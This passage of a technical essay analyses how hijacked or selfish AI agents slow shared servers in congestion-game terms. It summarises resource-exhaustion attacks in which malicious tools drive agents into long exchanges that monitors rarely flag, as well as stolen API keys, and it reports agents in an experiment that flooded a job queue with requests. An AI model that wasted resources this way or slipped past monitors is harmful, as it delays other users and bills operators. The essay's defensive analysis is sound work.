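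Clean agents in a pool have no planner, but an even simpler argument, again not from a published source, covers self-interested clean traffic that flows continuously. Let L be the delay when all traffic is clean. Suppose that some of it turned malicious and the remaining clean traffic then had to wait longer than L at equilibrium. Every server would have a delay above L, because otherwise clean traffic would move to a faster one. Each server that was in use before had a delay of exactly L, so it would now have to carry more traffic. The other servers had carried no traffic, so they could not carry less. The total traffic would therefore have grown, which is impossible. So with affine delay, compromised traffic that can use only one server at a time cannot slow self-interested clean traffic, even if the servers have different speeds.

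### One route through every server

The guarantee for load balancing games fails if one route crosses all the links. Babaioff and colleagues calculate the exact damage in their Theorem 6. They build a network with m parallel routes from start to finish. The middle link of each route has the same delay function, and all other links are free. Some of the free links run backwards, so a single long path can pass through all m middle links. Clean traffic gains nothing from that path, because it would be delayed on every middle link instead of just one.

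Without malice, each middle link carries a load X. Now let a share ε of the traffic turn malicious and take the long path. The clean traffic on each middle link falls to (1 − ε)X, but the whole malicious flow of εmX crosses every one of them. The load on each is therefore

(1 − ε)X + εmX = X × [1 + ε(m − 1)].

The load rises by m − 1 percent for every 1 percent of traffic that turns malicious. At the load where the delay function's relative slope is steepest, the delay rises by d times that percentage, where d is that slope. The price of malice, expressed as a rate, is therefore d(m − 1).

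With ten middle links and delay equal to load, d is 1 and the rate is 9. At a malicious share of 5 percent, this predicts a slowdown of 45 percent, from 10 to 14.5, which exactly matches the figure for the pool whose compromised agents can load all ten servers. The match is exact because delay is proportional to load. For steeper delay functions, the rate understates the harm unless the malicious share is tiny. If delay grows with the fourth power of load, the rate is 36, for a predicted delay 2.8 times as long at a malicious share of 5 percent. The actual factor is 1.45 to the fourth power, or about 4.4.

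The two factors in d(m − 1) need different remedies. The relative slope depends on how close the servers are to capacity, which the next section covers. The other factor depends on access, which an operator can often change without buying hardware.

### A version of the bound that uses reach

The published bound on the Price of Byzantine Anarchy does not account for reach, but a small change to Gairing's proof can add it. The result below is derived here and does not appear in his paper.

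Suppose that delay equals load and that each of the n agents is compromised with the same probability p. Let r be the largest number of resources that one compromised agent can load at once, and let m now stand for the expected malicious load on a given resource. Gairing replaces m with Δ on every resource, as if every compromised agent loaded every resource. But each compromised agent adds at most r units of load in total, so the sum of m over all resources is at most rΔ.

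In his proof, malicious load enters through the sum of ym, where y is the number of users a resource has at the optimum. If no resource has more than Y users there, this sum is at most YrΔ. Dividing by the number of agents turns Δ into p. The other steps stay as they were, and the result is Gairing's formula with Δ replaced by

B = r × p × Y / OPT,

where OPT is now the average delay at the optimum:

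PoB ≤ B + (3 + √(5 + 4B))/2.

When each agent has its own server, Y and OPT are both 1 and B is r × p. For 100 agents with a 5 percent risk, the bound is 9 at full reach, as before, and about 2.7 at a reach of one. Limiting reach makes a much larger difference in the pool of 10,000 agents with a 1 percent risk. Gairing's upper bound for that pool is 111.6, but if each compromised agent can load at most ten servers, B is 0.1 and the bound is about 2.8.

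Reach thus determines whether the number of compromised agents matters or only their share of the pool. If a pool grows tenfold at a constant risk per agent, full reach puts ten times as many attackers on every server. With a fixed reach, there are still ten times as many attackers, but they must spread over a number of servers that has grown too. An operator who cannot lower the risk per agent as the pool grows can therefore still keep a useful guarantee by keeping reach constant.

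The formula gives a weak bound when one resource is far more crowded at the optimum than one would expect from an agent's average delay, because Y/OPT is then large and so is B. The large B reflects a real danger, since compromised agents with a small reach would all choose that resource. In such a pool, B may exceed Δ, and then Gairing's original formula gives the better bound.

### Agents that send more than one unit of load

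All these results assume that a compromised agent adds at most one unit of load to each resource. Babaioff's group had to make a similar assumption, because a malicious player that can travel in cycles through a network can increase the load without limit. The game then has no equilibrium, and a price of malice cannot be defined. An AI agent that calls the same tool over and over increases load in the same way, and only a limit on its requests or its running time will stop it.

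Suppose there is some limit, so that a compromised agent adds at most w times the load that a clean agent would. The upper bound extends directly, though this extension too is derived here. In Gairing's proof, a clean agent that considers switching expects at most Δ units of malicious load on a resource. It now expects at most wΔ. No other step involves the malicious load, so for equal probabilities

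PoB ≤ wΔ + (3 + √(5 + 4wΔ))/2.

With Δ = 5 and w = 10, the bound rises from 9 to about 59. Actual delays can come close to this bound. In the pool with one server per agent and full reach, the clean agents' delay is 50.5 times the optimum.

If compromised agents differ in how much load they send, wΔ becomes the sum, over all agents, of each agent's probability of compromise times the load it would then send. A few agents with very high load limits can dominate that sum. For example, if each of 100 agents has a 0.05 probability of compromise, and 99 can send no more than the normal load while one can send a thousand times as much, the sum is 99 × 0.05 + 1,000 × 0.05, or about 55. The single agent accounts for 50 of it.

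A compromised agent can cause much the same delay by putting more load on each resource as by reaching more resources. With the ten shared servers, sending ten times the normal load to one server raises the expected delay to 14.55, compared with 14.5 for sending the normal load to all ten. In the formula that includes reach, B is likewise multiplied by w. A limit on reach alone or on requests per server alone is therefore incomplete. The quantity to limit is their product, the total load that one agent can put on the pool at one time.

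### Measured amplification

Several studies from 2026 measured how much more an agent consumes when someone manipulates it into wasting resources. Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026) report the largest proportional increase in output in *Beyond Max Tokens*. They tested six language models on 464 queries from two collections of tool-use tasks, once with normal tools and once with tools that drew the agent into long, unnecessary exchanges before returning the correct result. In the most extreme case, output per query rose from 87 tokens (the word fragments a model reads and writes) to 57,255, or 658 times as much. The smallest increase for any model was about 65-fold.

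The agents usually still completed their tasks. In 76 to 96 percent of the attacked queries, depending on the model and the collection, the agent consumed excess resources and still answered correctly. Monitors that inspected the agent's output or its full sequence of actions flagged fewer than 3 percent of the attacks. Such an agent counts as compromised in the bound even when it completes its owner's task, because its load is no longer that of a clean agent. An operator who estimates Δ by counting failed tasks would miss most of these agents.

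Zhou and colleagues ran their experiments in a simulator. *Clawdrain* (Dong and Lu, 2026) tested a related attack in a full installation of the agent framework OpenClaw with real billing, and found much smaller ratios. Across three commercial models, the attack raised input tokens to between 2.74 and 16.4 times those of a normal request, and output tokens to between 2.1 and 15.6 times. The ratios were smaller partly because a real agent sends long instructions and tool descriptions with every call, so a normal request already used between 13,000 and 61,000 input tokens. The models also found shortcuts, such as writing a short program to do the tedious work.

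Even 16.4 can overstate the extra computation, since providers store and reuse the results for text that a model has already processed. Dong and Lu count new and reused input separately. At the strongest setting, new input rose about 16-fold for Gemini 2.5 Pro, but only about 1.5-fold for DeepSeek V4 Flash and 1.6-fold for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

In *OverServe* (Yu, Mamo and colleagues, 2026), the attacker is a customer of a shared software service whose provider pays for the model calls. The team tested four models on selected tasks from nine benchmarks and found that the number of requests rose by up to 94-fold. In one task, the agent made 200 calls instead of five in all three repetitions, and stopped only because it had used up its budget of 200 steps. The operator chooses this budget, which fixed w at 40. The attack worked only while other activity on the service continued, so a provider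 that tests new tools in isolation may see nothing wrong.

An even larger number, 14,293, appears in Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Persistent Billable State*, but it measures something else. It is the total input of a session divided by the input of the session's first call. A session with N calls, a starting prompt of P tokens and T new tokens from each tool result has a total input of

N × P + N(N − 1)/2 × T,

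because each call processes all earlier results again. A harmless session of ten calls, with P = 1,000 and T = 100, already scores 14.5 on this measure. The prices are easier to compare: the most expensive attacked session cost $3.40, against a maximum of $0.025 for a benign one, a factor of about 136. The same study reviewed the code of 95 randomly chosen public tool servers and connectors, and found that only one of them limited cost.

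The next table shows what the delay would be in a pool of 100 agents with a 5 percent risk if some of these ratios translated fully into load. Delays are given as multiples of the best achievable delay, and the compromised agents can load every server.

| Load of a compromised agent, relative to a clean one | Upper bound on PoB | One server per agent | Ten shared servers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 5.95 | 1.45 |
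| 2.74 (lowest input ratio in Dong and Lu) | 19.1 | 14.6 | 2.3 |
| 16.4 (highest input ratio in Dong and Lu) | 92.6 | 82.2 | 9.1 |
| 40 (the 200-step case in Yu and colleagues) | 216 | 199 | 20.8 |
| 658 (highest output ratio in Zhou and colleagues) | 3,349 | 3,258 | 327 |

The last row is almost certainly unrealistic. Zhou's team also measured how much the attack slowed a normal workload on the same machine. For the model Llama-3.3-70B on one of the two collections, output per query rose 395-fold, and peak use of the GPU's cache, the memory that holds the text being processed, rose from 0.3 to 66.1 percent, about 220-fold. But the normal workload slowed only by a factor of 2.1. Across all models and both collections, peak cache use under attack was between 35 and 74 percent, and the normal workload slowed by a factor of 1.5 to 2.9.

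A ratio of tokens per query mainly reflects how much longer one query runs than another. An agent that waits for each answer before sending its next request occupies only one place on a server at a time, however long its task becomes. If a clean agent keeps its place busy a tenth of the time, a compromised agent that also waits for answers can occupy a place at most ten times as much, although it may use more memory while there. The measured slowdown of 1.5 to 2.9 times is a better guide to delay than the token counts, at least while the cache still has room. It was measured on one type of machine with a fixed number of simultaneous queries, so an operator would need to repeat the measurement before relying on it.

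### Stolen access

Someone who steals an API key can send requests in parallel without waiting for each answer, so w depends on the provider's limits.

METR, an organisation that tests the abilities of advanced AI models, reported such a theft from its own systems (METR, 2026). In March 2026 an attacker found an agent that a researcher had put online with faulty access control, and obtained its key to publicly available models. Over three weeks the attacker used about $600,000 worth of free credits that the model's developer had given METR. METR's own work regularly uses many tokens and produces many spurious errors, so its staff did not treat rate-limit errors as a warning. Not all users could see on its dashboard which requests had hit a limit, and there was no way to set a spending limit on that kind of key.

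The rate-limit errors are the most relevant detail for the Price of Malice, because clean users would see them if a thief were using up a shared quota. METR does not report whether the theft delayed its own work, and that would have been hard to tell with its monitoring at the time.

Google responded to several thefts of this kind in 2026, at companies in finance, retail, technology and transport. Google's *The Rise of LLMJacking* (2026) puts the cost to victims at hundreds of thousands of dollars. Muncaster (2026), in *LLMJacking is Costing Some Businesses Up to $1m*, cites Google's report for fraudulent charges of more than $100,000 in a single day in some incidents, and totals of up to $1 million before the victims revoked access.

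Neither organisation gives a ratio to normal use, but a report on a smaller case does. *API key breach triggers $82K Gemini bill for developer team* (Tech Newsday, 2026) describes a small company in Mexico that usually spent about $180 a month and was billed $82,314 for roughly two days. The article puts the increase at about 455-fold, but that compares two days with a month, and the increase per day was almost 7,000-fold. Business Standard (2026) describes a case from May 2026, investigated by the security company CrowdStrike, with nearly 200,000 requests in two minutes. The pool of 100 agents would send 1,200 requests in that time if each agent called a model once every ten seconds.

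The weighted bound can include a thief as an additional player by adding to the expected malicious load the probability of a theft times the load the thief would send. Suppose there is a 1 percent chance that a thief is active at a given time, sending as much load as 1,000 clean agents. This adds 10 to the expected malicious load, twice what the five hijacked agents add, and raises the bound from 9 to about 20.5. The average doesn't show that the theft makes no difference 99 percent of the time and may make the pool unusable during the remaining 1 percent.

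Thieves usually don't want to slow anyone down. Google says they aim to make money from the models, often by reselling access through intermediaries, and a victim who notices delays may revoke the key. The upper bound still holds because it depends on the load, not the thief's motive. In the load balancing games of Chakrabarty and colleagues, a thief who only looks for the fastest server would do as much harm as a saboteur with the same amount of traffic.

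Delay is often the smaller part of the loss. The social cost excludes what compromised agents spend, but the owner of a hijacked agent or stolen key has to pay for it. If a provider adds capacity whenever demand rises, clean agents may not be delayed and the Price of Malice may stay near 1 while the owner's bill reaches a million dollars. An operator who pays by use therefore needs a separate spending limit.

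The social cost also omits stolen data. During a second attack on METR, in May 2026, a faulty public interface made some sensitive model outputs accessible in principle. METR found no sign that the attackers had obtained them, but a few ordinary database queries would have been enough to do so, without measurably changing anyone's delay.

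## Delay near capacity, hard quotas and retries

The guarantees so far assume that delay rises in a straight line with load, which is nearly true for a lightly loaded server. Suppose a server can complete C requests per second and receives x per second. If requests arrive at random and their lengths follow an exponential distribution, the standard formula from queueing theory gives an average delay of 1/(C − x). The server's utilisation, ρ = x/C, is the share of its capacity in use. At low utilisation, the formula is close to the straight line 1/C + x/C². The line underestimates the delay by a fraction ρ², which is 1 percent at a utilisation of 10 percent, 25 percent at 50 percent and 81 percent at 90 percent.

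The relative slope, the percentage rise in delay for a 1 percent rise in load, shows where the line stops being usable. For the queue formula it is

x/(C − x) = ρ/(1 − ρ),

so it is 1 at 50 percent utilisation, 9 at 90 percent and 99 at 99 percent. A straight line with a non-negative slope and starting value never has a relative slope above 1. Above 50 percent utilisation, no line that meets Gairing's conditions can therefore match both the delay and its rate of increase. Fitting a line to measurements from a busy server produces the negative starting value that voids even the 5/2 guarantee.

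Some models of AI services assume that congestion rises linearly with load. *Pricing Online LLM Services with Data-Calibrated Stackelberg Routing Game* (Guo, Bai and Jin, 2025) sets congestion equal to load divided by capacity and fits its model to traffic on OpenRouter, which passes requests on to many providers. The model closely fits how customers divide their traffic, with an R² of about 0.90, but that division also depends on price and reputation, so the fit is weak evidence about delay on a server that is nearly full.

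### Ten servers at 90 percent

Suppose ten identical servers run at 90 percent utilisation and malicious traffic crosses all ten, as in Babaioff and colleagues' network. Their price of malice, with the relative slope taken at the current load, is 9 × (10 − 1) = 81. At this rate, delay would rise by 81 percent if 1 percent of the traffic turned malicious.

The load on every server rises by 9 percent, from 90 to 98.1 percent of capacity, which cuts spare capacity from 10 to 1.9 percent. Delay is inversely proportional to spare capacity, so it becomes 5.3 times as long. For a malicious share ε, the exact factor is 1/(1 − 81ε).

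| Malicious share of traffic | Delay predicted by the rate | Delay from the queue formula |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 percent | 1.08 times | 1.09 times |
| 0.5 percent | 1.41 times | 1.68 times |
| 1 percent | 1.81 times | 5.3 times |
| 1.2 percent | 1.97 times | 36 times |
| 1.23 percent (1/81) | 2 times | no limit |

Babaioff and colleagues defined their measure as a first-order effect and noted that the definition could be changed to include smaller terms. The factor 1/(1 − 81ε) equals 1 + 81ε + (81ε)² + …, and the rate keeps only the first two terms. The omitted terms are negligible while 81ε is far below 1, but they are not small at a malicious share of 1 percent, where 81ε is already 0.81. For this formula the rate is still useful because its inverse, 1/81, is exactly the malicious share of traffic at which the servers saturate and the pool fails.

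In the pool of 100 agents, one compromised agent that loads all ten servers accounts for 1 percent of the traffic, and two such agents are enough to saturate the servers. If each agent has a 5 percent risk of being compromised, the chance that at least two are compromised is about 96 percent. When delay was proportional to load, five such agents increased it by only 45 percent.

The formula assumes that requests keep arriving at the same rate however long the wait becomes. This fits a thief with a stolen key, or an agent that sends requests in parallel. An agent that waits for each answer sends requests more slowly as the delay grows. Suppose n such agents share a server that needs S seconds per request, and each spends Z seconds on other work between requests. Once the server is always busy, it completes one request every S seconds, so each agent gets an answer every nS seconds on average.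 The agent spends Z of those seconds on other work, so the delay is nS − Z. If S is 1 and Z is 9, twenty agents wait about 11 seconds each and forty wait about 31. The delay stays finite and again grows linearly with n, but the constant term, −Z, is negative, so Gairing's proof doesn't cover this case either.

### Guarantees for steeper delay

Theorists have studied the Price of Anarchy well beyond linear delay functions. Steeper delay makes selfish choices more harmful, as an example with two servers shows. One server always takes one second, and the other takes x<sup>d</sup> seconds when it handles a share x of the traffic. Selfish traffic all goes to the second server because it never takes longer than the first, so everyone waits one second. A planner would send part of the traffic to the first server. With d = 1, this lowers the average to 0.75 seconds. With a large d, moving only a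 little traffic brings the average close to zero.

Roughgarden (2002), in *The Price of Anarchy is Independent of the Network Topology*, proved that when flow is continuous and delay is polynomial, no network, however complicated, has a higher Price of Anarchy than this example. The Price of Anarchy is far higher when agents can't divide their load. Awerbuch, Azar and Epstein showed in *The Price of Routing Unsplittable Flow* that it then grows roughly like d raised to a multiple of d. Aland and colleagues proved the exact formula, which *A Unifying Tool for Bounding the Quality of Non-Cooperative Solutions* (2011) gives. The table applies both formulas.

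| Highest power of load in the delay | Price of Anarchy, continuous flow | Price of Anarchy, indivisible agents |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.33 | 2.5 |
| 2 | 1.63 | 9.6 |
| 3 | 1.90 | 41.5 |
| 4 | 2.15 | 268 |

*The Price of Anarchy is Unbounded for Congestion Games with Superpolynomial Latency* (2013) proves that if delay grows faster than every polynomial, the Price of Anarchy can increase without limit as more players join, even if the resources stay the same.

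The queue formula has a finite Price of Anarchy only if some capacity is certain to stay free. If the smallest server has capacity u and the total traffic R is less than u, Roughgarden's bound for continuous flow is

½ × (1 + √(u/(u − R))).

That is a strict condition, since any single server must be able to carry all the traffic. Roughgarden (2009) later gave a more practical form of the result: if a fraction β of every link's capacity is unused, delay under selfish routing is at most ½(1 + 1/√β) times the optimum. This bound is about 2.1 with 10 percent unused and 5.5 with 1 percent.

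No published bound on the Price of Malice covers polynomial delay or queues. Gairing's bound requires affine delay, and Babaioff's group left the question of an upper bound open. Roughgarden's result for queues does not carry over directly, because it depends on spare capacity that malicious traffic uses up.

A conditional bound is possible, though. The one below is derived here and does not come from a published source. Suppose malicious traffic puts a steady load g on a server of capacity C. Clean traffic x then has a delay of 1/((C − g) − x), exactly as it would on a smaller server without malice, and Roughgarden's result applies to these smaller servers. Let β be the fraction of each smaller server that stays unused at equilibrium. Let γ be the largest share that malicious traffic takes of the capacity a server would have free at the optimum of the clean pool. Then the clean delay is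 at most

½(1 + 1/√β) / (1 − γ)

times that optimum. With ten servers at 50 percent utilisation and 1 percent of traffic crossing all of them, γ is 0.1, β is about 0.48 and the bound is 1.36. The actual factor is 1.10. At 90 percent utilisation, the same attack gives a bound of about 40, against an actual factor of 5.3. The bound assumes continuous traffic of one kind and a malicious load that doesn't fluctuate. It is also less of an advance guarantee than Gairing's, since the operator has to know how much capacity will remain free during an attack.

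### Load that moves around

A fluctuating load does more harm than a steady one if delay is convex, meaning that each further unit of load adds more delay than the one before. Babaioff and colleagues give an example in which one unit of clean traffic and one unit of malicious traffic share two servers, each with a delay equal to the square of its load. If the malicious traffic concentrates on one server, clean traffic moves to the other, and the malicious traffic can then cause more delay by following, so no pure equilibrium exists. *The Effect of Malice on the Social Optimum* reports the same difficulty when a planner directs the clean traffic.

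In one equilibrium, clean traffic splits evenly and all the malicious traffic goes to one server chosen by coin toss. A clean user then faces a load of 0.5 half the time and 1.5 the other half, for an average delay of (0.25 + 2.25)/2 = 1.25. If the malicious traffic also split evenly, the average load would be the same, but every server would have a load of 1 and a delay of 1.

Because of this, compromised traffic that can use only one server at a time can slow clean traffic, which it cannot do when delay is affine. Suppose the ten servers again run at 90 percent on average, and 1 percent of the traffic is malicious and all goes to one server, chosen at random. That server runs at 98.1 percent and has a delay of 52.6, in units of the time an idle server needs for a request. The other nine have a delay of about 9.2. The average delay for clean traffic rises from 10 to 13.5, so an attack with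 a reach of one causes a 35 percent slowdown. The malicious traffic has to stay on each server long enough for a queue to build up, and move before clean traffic can adapt.

The effect also requires coordination, which a single attacker who controls all the hijacked agents can provide by moving them together. If many hijacked agents choose their servers independently, their load evens out and the effect mostly disappears. Babaioff et al. make this point about a crowd of tiny malicious players, whose separate random choices add up to a steady flow.

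The load on a server varies with the number of compromised agents. Suppose each of 100 agents has its own server with a capacity of 11 units, and compromised agents load every server. If each agent has a 5 percent risk of being compromised, the expected load is 5.95 units, or 54 percent of capacity. But there is about a 3 percent chance that ten or more of the other agents are compromised, which saturates the server. If that state lasts, the queue formula gives no finite average delay. Gairing's model uses only the expected load, so it would not capture this risk.

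Roughgarden also treats a more general queue, in which waiting time depends on the variance of request lengths. If a server handles one request at a time, each takes one second, and utilisation is 80 percent, a request waits two seconds on average before its turn. If one request in a thousand instead takes 50 seconds, total work rises by only 5 percent, but the average wait rises to 8.7 seconds. The same extra work in one-second requests would raise it to 2.6 seconds. Occasional long requests therefore cause more delay at a tool or database that works through its requests in order than at a model server that processes many side by side.

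### Quotas that reject requests

Many agent pools buy access to servers through an API, and the provider rejects requests above a quota. A quota is the extreme case of convex delay, because it has no effect below the limit and blocks every request above it.

Agents in the same company usually share these limits. OpenAI sets them for the organisation and the project, not for individual users, and some groups of models share one limit. Anthropic's *Rate limits* describes limits for the whole organisation. A company can add lower limits for its workspaces, but a workspace without one may use the organisation's full quota. Google applies its Gemini limits to each project, not to each API key, so giving every agent its own key does not give them separate quotas. Mistral AI's *Usage limits* describes rate limits for each workspace. One compromised agent can use up the quota it shares with the other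 agents in its organisation, project or workspace.

How easily a compromised agent can use up a shared token quota depends on what the provider counts. OpenAI counts the larger of two numbers, the maximum answer length a request allows and an estimate based on the text sent. An agent can therefore use up the quota by allowing very long answers, even if the answers turn out short. This doesn't work with Anthropic, which counts only the output the model actually produces. OpenAI can also reject requests that are within the quota if traffic has risen too quickly, so a sudden burst from one agent may cause errors for others.

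Spending caps can stop a pool for much longer than rate limits. Anthropic's Build tier has a monthly cap of $1,000. An organisation that reaches it loses access until the first of the next month, unless it obtains a higher limit. A compromised agent that uses up the cap on the third of the month could block clean agents for four weeks, and retrying would not help.

Anthropic's documentation also shows how partial separation works. If an organisation has 40,000 input tokens per minute and limits one workspace to 30,000, the other workspaces keep at least 10,000 between them. A company could put the agents that read untrusted web pages in the limited workspace. Those agents could still use up each other's share unless each agent has its own limit.

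### From rejection to retries

An agent normally retries a failed request. Suppose a quota allows 1,000 requests a minute, clean agents need 600 and a compromised agent sends another 600. If the provider accepts requests at random up to the limit, five in six get through and clean agents lose 100 a minute. If the clean agents retry until they succeed, they make 900 attempts a minute and the acceptance rate falls to two in three, but all 600 of their requests eventually get through. The compromised agent doesn't retry, so only 400 of its requests are accepted. Retries help the clean agents here because a rejected request uses none of the server's capacity.

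Research on queues whose users learn where to send their requests makes the same assumption and reaches favourable results. In *Stability and Learning in Strategic Queuing Systems* (2020), users resend whatever the servers did not process, and each does on average about as well as it would have done with its best fixed choice of server (no-regret play). Backlogs then stay bounded if the servers have twice the capacity that a central scheduler would need and serve older requests first. *Virtues of Patience in Strategic Queuing Systems* (Gaitonde and Tardos, 2020) showed that about 1.58 times the capacity a central scheduler would need is enough if the users are patient and maximise their long-run success.

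*Learning in Strategic Queuing with Geometric Recharge* (Palma Foster and Tardos, 2026) establishes exactly how much capacity is required when each server can hold one request and rejects all others while full, as in the model of *Learning in Strategic Queuing Systems with Small Buffers* (2025). If no user produces new requests at a rate above λ per time step, the system needs 1/(1 − λ) times the minimum capacity. For 100 agents that each produce a request in 5 percent of steps, that is only about 5 percent more than the minimum.

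Palma Foster and Tardos consider how often the least busy server is free. If it is often free, any agent with a long backlog could have used it, so an agent without regret must get requests through at least that often. If it is rarely free, all the servers are busy almost all the time and the total backlog shrinks. They combine the total backlog and the longest queue into one quantity, which must therefore fall on average whenever it is large.

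The theorem has no malicious players, but the argument extends to them, in a step that is derived here. Malicious requests take up service that clean requests could have used, and no other part of the proof changes. Backlogs of clean requests therefore stay bounded if

clean request rate + malicious request rate < (1 − λ) × total capacity,

where λ now refers to clean agents only. Suppose the ten servers can complete nine requests per step in total. Ninety-five clean agents produce 4.75. The five compromised agents can then send up to 3.8 between them, about 15 times their normal rate, before the guarantee fails. It makes no difference what they are trying to do or which servers they choose. The result does not say how long clean agents wait, only that their backlog doesn't grow forever, and it requires that they really do learn without regret.

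It also breaks down if rejecting requests takes up capacity. Suppose the quota of 1,000 requests a minute is now the capacity of a server, and turning a request away takes 1 percent as much work as serving it. If a compromised agent sends 6,000 requests a minute, the server can complete at most about 576 of the 600 requests the clean agents need, however often they retry. The clean agents' further retries take up more capacity, so fewer requests succeed. At 100,000 attempts a minute, the server would do nothing except reject. If rejections took no work, the same clean agents would have got all 600 requests through.

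A provider's quota can have a similar effect even if its servers have spare capacity. According to OpenAI's documentation, failed requests count towards the per-minute limit, so an agent that keeps resending them helps keep the quota exhausted. The documentation also warns that nested retry loops multiply requests. If a software library, an agent and the program supervising the agent each make three attempts, one failed task can cause 27 requests.

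OpenAI recommends that clients wait longer after each failed request and add a small random delay so that they don't all retry at once. This works well when every agent in the pool does it, but a compromised agent has no reason to wait and takes the capacity that the others leave free. Several of OpenAI's sample programs stop after six attempts. If each attempt independently has a 10 percent chance of success, a clean agent that stops after six will fail 53 percent of the time.

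### Overload without an attacker

Clean agents can produce this kind of overload by themselves. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes an experiment in which agents managed job queues for a system with limited bandwidth. When they had no other way to coordinate, they soon set up background programs that requested a place 30 times per second. In one run the system received 2.4 million job requests and accepted 117. Each agent was just trying to get its own jobs through.

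The published account doesn't give the number of agents, the length of the run or the number of jobs the system could have accepted under good coordination. One program polling 30 times a second could have sent the 2.4 million requests in 22 hours, and twenty could have sent them in a little over an hour. Without the missing figures, nobody can compute a Price of Anarchy from this run, and the system may have accepted all the jobs it had room for. The experiment does show that current agents can turn to flooding without being hijacked. Anthropic also found that agents built on the same model tend to make the same choice. In another of its experiments, 18 of 30 agents that started together gave a branch of their code the same name. Agents this similar may also retry at the same moment, unless their software adds the random delay.

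A congestion game has a fixed load per resource, so it cannot represent what these agents did. In *A Packet Dropping Mechanism for Efficient Operation of M/M/1 Queues*, Gai, Liu and Krishnamachari (2011) studied a single queue whose users set their own request rates, each weighing throughput against delay. The Price of Anarchy in this queue grows at least in proportion to the number of users. With 100 clean agents, self-interest alone could then do far more harm than the 5/2 in Gairing's setting, and a compromised agent might make little measurable difference. Gai and colleagues propose that the server drop requests at random, more often as total traffic rises, which can bring the Price of Anarchy as close to 1 as desired. This works by changing what selfish users gain from sending more, so it gives an attacker no reason to stop.

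## Whether AI agents settle as the bound requires

Gairing's bound holds only if no clean agent could shorten its expected delay by changing its own choice while the others keep theirs. In some pools no fixed set of choices meets this condition, and in others the agents may never find one that does. But over many rounds, almost the same bound holds under a weaker condition, the no-regret play that the last section introduced for queues.

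### Pools with no stable arrangement

Without malice, every self-interested move lowers Rosenthal's potential, so the moves must end. A malicious player's moves can raise it again. This is what rules out a pure equilibrium in the two-server example by Babaioff and colleagues from the last section. If a share a of the one unit of clean traffic and a share b of the one unit of malicious traffic use the first server, the clean traffic's total delay is

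a(a + b)² + (1 − a)(2 − a − b)².

For any given a, this expression is convex in b, so it is largest when b is 0 or 1. The malicious traffic therefore does the most harm when it all goes to one server, and it follows the clean traffic from one server to the other. The game resembles matching pennies, in which one player wins if two coins match and the other wins if they differ.

The chase depends on the shape of the delay function. Babaioff's group proved that a pure equilibrium always exists if delay is linear or otherwise concave, meaning that each further unit of load adds no more delay than the one before. The proof treats the game as a contest between two players, one routing all the clean traffic to minimise the potential and the other routing the malicious traffic to maximise the clean traffic's delay. With concave delay, neither player can gain by randomising over routings instead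 of splitting traffic among them, so a standard fixed-point theorem guarantees an equilibrium. Delay on a busy queue is convex, so the result does not cover servers near capacity. For those servers, only the equilibrium in which the malicious player randomises, mentioned in the first section, is certain to exist. The clean traffic can still keep to fixed routes in that equilibrium.

If agents are indivisible, even straight-line delay does not guarantee a pure equilibrium. Gairing settled the case of identical servers where each agent uses one server and has the same probability p of being compromised. A pure equilibrium then exists if and only if p is at most 1/2 and the number of servers either divides the number of agents or is two.

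The pool of 100 agents on ten servers passes this test, but it fails if one agent leaves. Suppose that when all 99 remaining agents are clean, nine servers have ten agents each and the tenth has nine. A compromised agent does the most harm on a server with ten clean agents, so it avoids the tenth server. If the compromised agents spread evenly over the other nine, a clean agent there expects a load of 10.1. It would expect 9.55 on the tenth server, so it moves. The server it left now has nine agents, which gives clean agents on the other servers the same reason to move there.

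Even finding out whether a pool can settle is hard in general. Gairing proved that deciding whether a pure equilibrium exists is NP-complete, so no known method solves every large case in a reasonable time. This remains true if each agent uses a single resource, delay is proportional to load and only one agent can be malicious. It also remains true if each agent can choose from at most four resources and at most three agents can use any one resource.

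In Gairing's proof, one agent in the pool, when compromised, follows a second agent around three servers. The second agent can always move to an empty one, so the two never settle unless the second agent has a fourth server to itself. Gairing arranges the other agents so that they can leave the fourth server free only if a given logical formula has a solution. Deciding whether such a pool settles is therefore at least as hard as deciding whether such a formula has one, which is a famously hard problem.

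The bound still holds. Every finite game has a mixed equilibrium, and Gairing's upper bound covers mixed equilibria too. The 99 agents also come close to a pure equilibrium, since switching saves a clean agent only about 5 percent of its delay. To settle, however, agents would have to randomise with the right probabilities or accept small losses that they could avoid.

### Doing well on average

Blum, Hajiaghayi and colleagues (2007), in *Regret Minimization and the Price of Total Anarchy*, doubt that self-interested players will usually reach an equilibrium. Finding one can be computationally hard even with two players. In a mixed equilibrium, an agent has no direct reason to keep to its probabilities, because all the choices it mixes are equally good for it.

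Some results assume only that agents have little regret. An agent's regret is its average delay over many rounds minus the average delay it would have had by always making its best single choice, with the other agents' choices held fixed. If an agent waited 12 seconds on average and would have waited 11 by always using server 4, its best single choice, its regret is 1 second. Having little regret is a weaker condition than being at an equilibrium, where no agent has any regret.

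Simple methods, such as the weighted majority algorithm, can meet the bound's requirement. The algorithm keeps a weight for each server, lowers the weights of servers that turned out to be slow, and picks a server at random with probability proportional to its weight. It requires no information about the number of agents, their goals or how they choose.

Blum and colleagues define the price of total anarchy as the average social cost of play without regret, divided by the optimum. For congestion games with affine delay it is 2.5, the same as the Price of Anarchy, and this holds even if the players never settle. Blum and colleagues also show that players without regret can cycle forever in another kind of game, in which sellers choose where to set up their stalls.

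The match follows from the proof of the 5/2 bound in the first section, which uses the equilibrium condition only once for each player, to show that the player would not benefit from switching to its bundle at the optimum. This bundle stays the same whatever the others do, so a player without regret satisfies the same inequality on average over the rounds, and the rest of the proof is unchanged.

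Roughgarden, in *The Price of Anarchy*, generalizes this observation by showing that any bound proved by this standard method, called smoothness, extends automatically to play without regret. The method compares any two arrangements of the players by having each player in turn switch alone from its choice in the first to its choice in the second. If the players' costs after these switches always sum to at most λ times the total cost of the second arrangement plus μ times that of the first, with μ below 1, the Price of Anarchy is at most λ/(1 − μ). In the proof of the 5/2 bound, λ is 5/3 and μ is 1/3.

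### Regret with compromised agents in the pool

Blum and colleagues' theorem on congestion games requires every player to have little regret, so it does not cover compromised agents. Their results for two other families of games allow any number of players to behave arbitrarily. In the first, the game of sellers and stalls, a seller without regret still makes at least about half of its fair share of the sales. In the second, which includes firms that share the markets they enter, the total value is at least half of what the players without regret could achieve by themselves. That total includes value that goes to the arbitrary players, so the players without regret are not guaranteed that half.

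Blum and colleagues also warn that in some games arbitrary players can worsen the outcome without limit. In a congestion game, any bound must at least grow with the number of such players, as in the pool with one server per agent.

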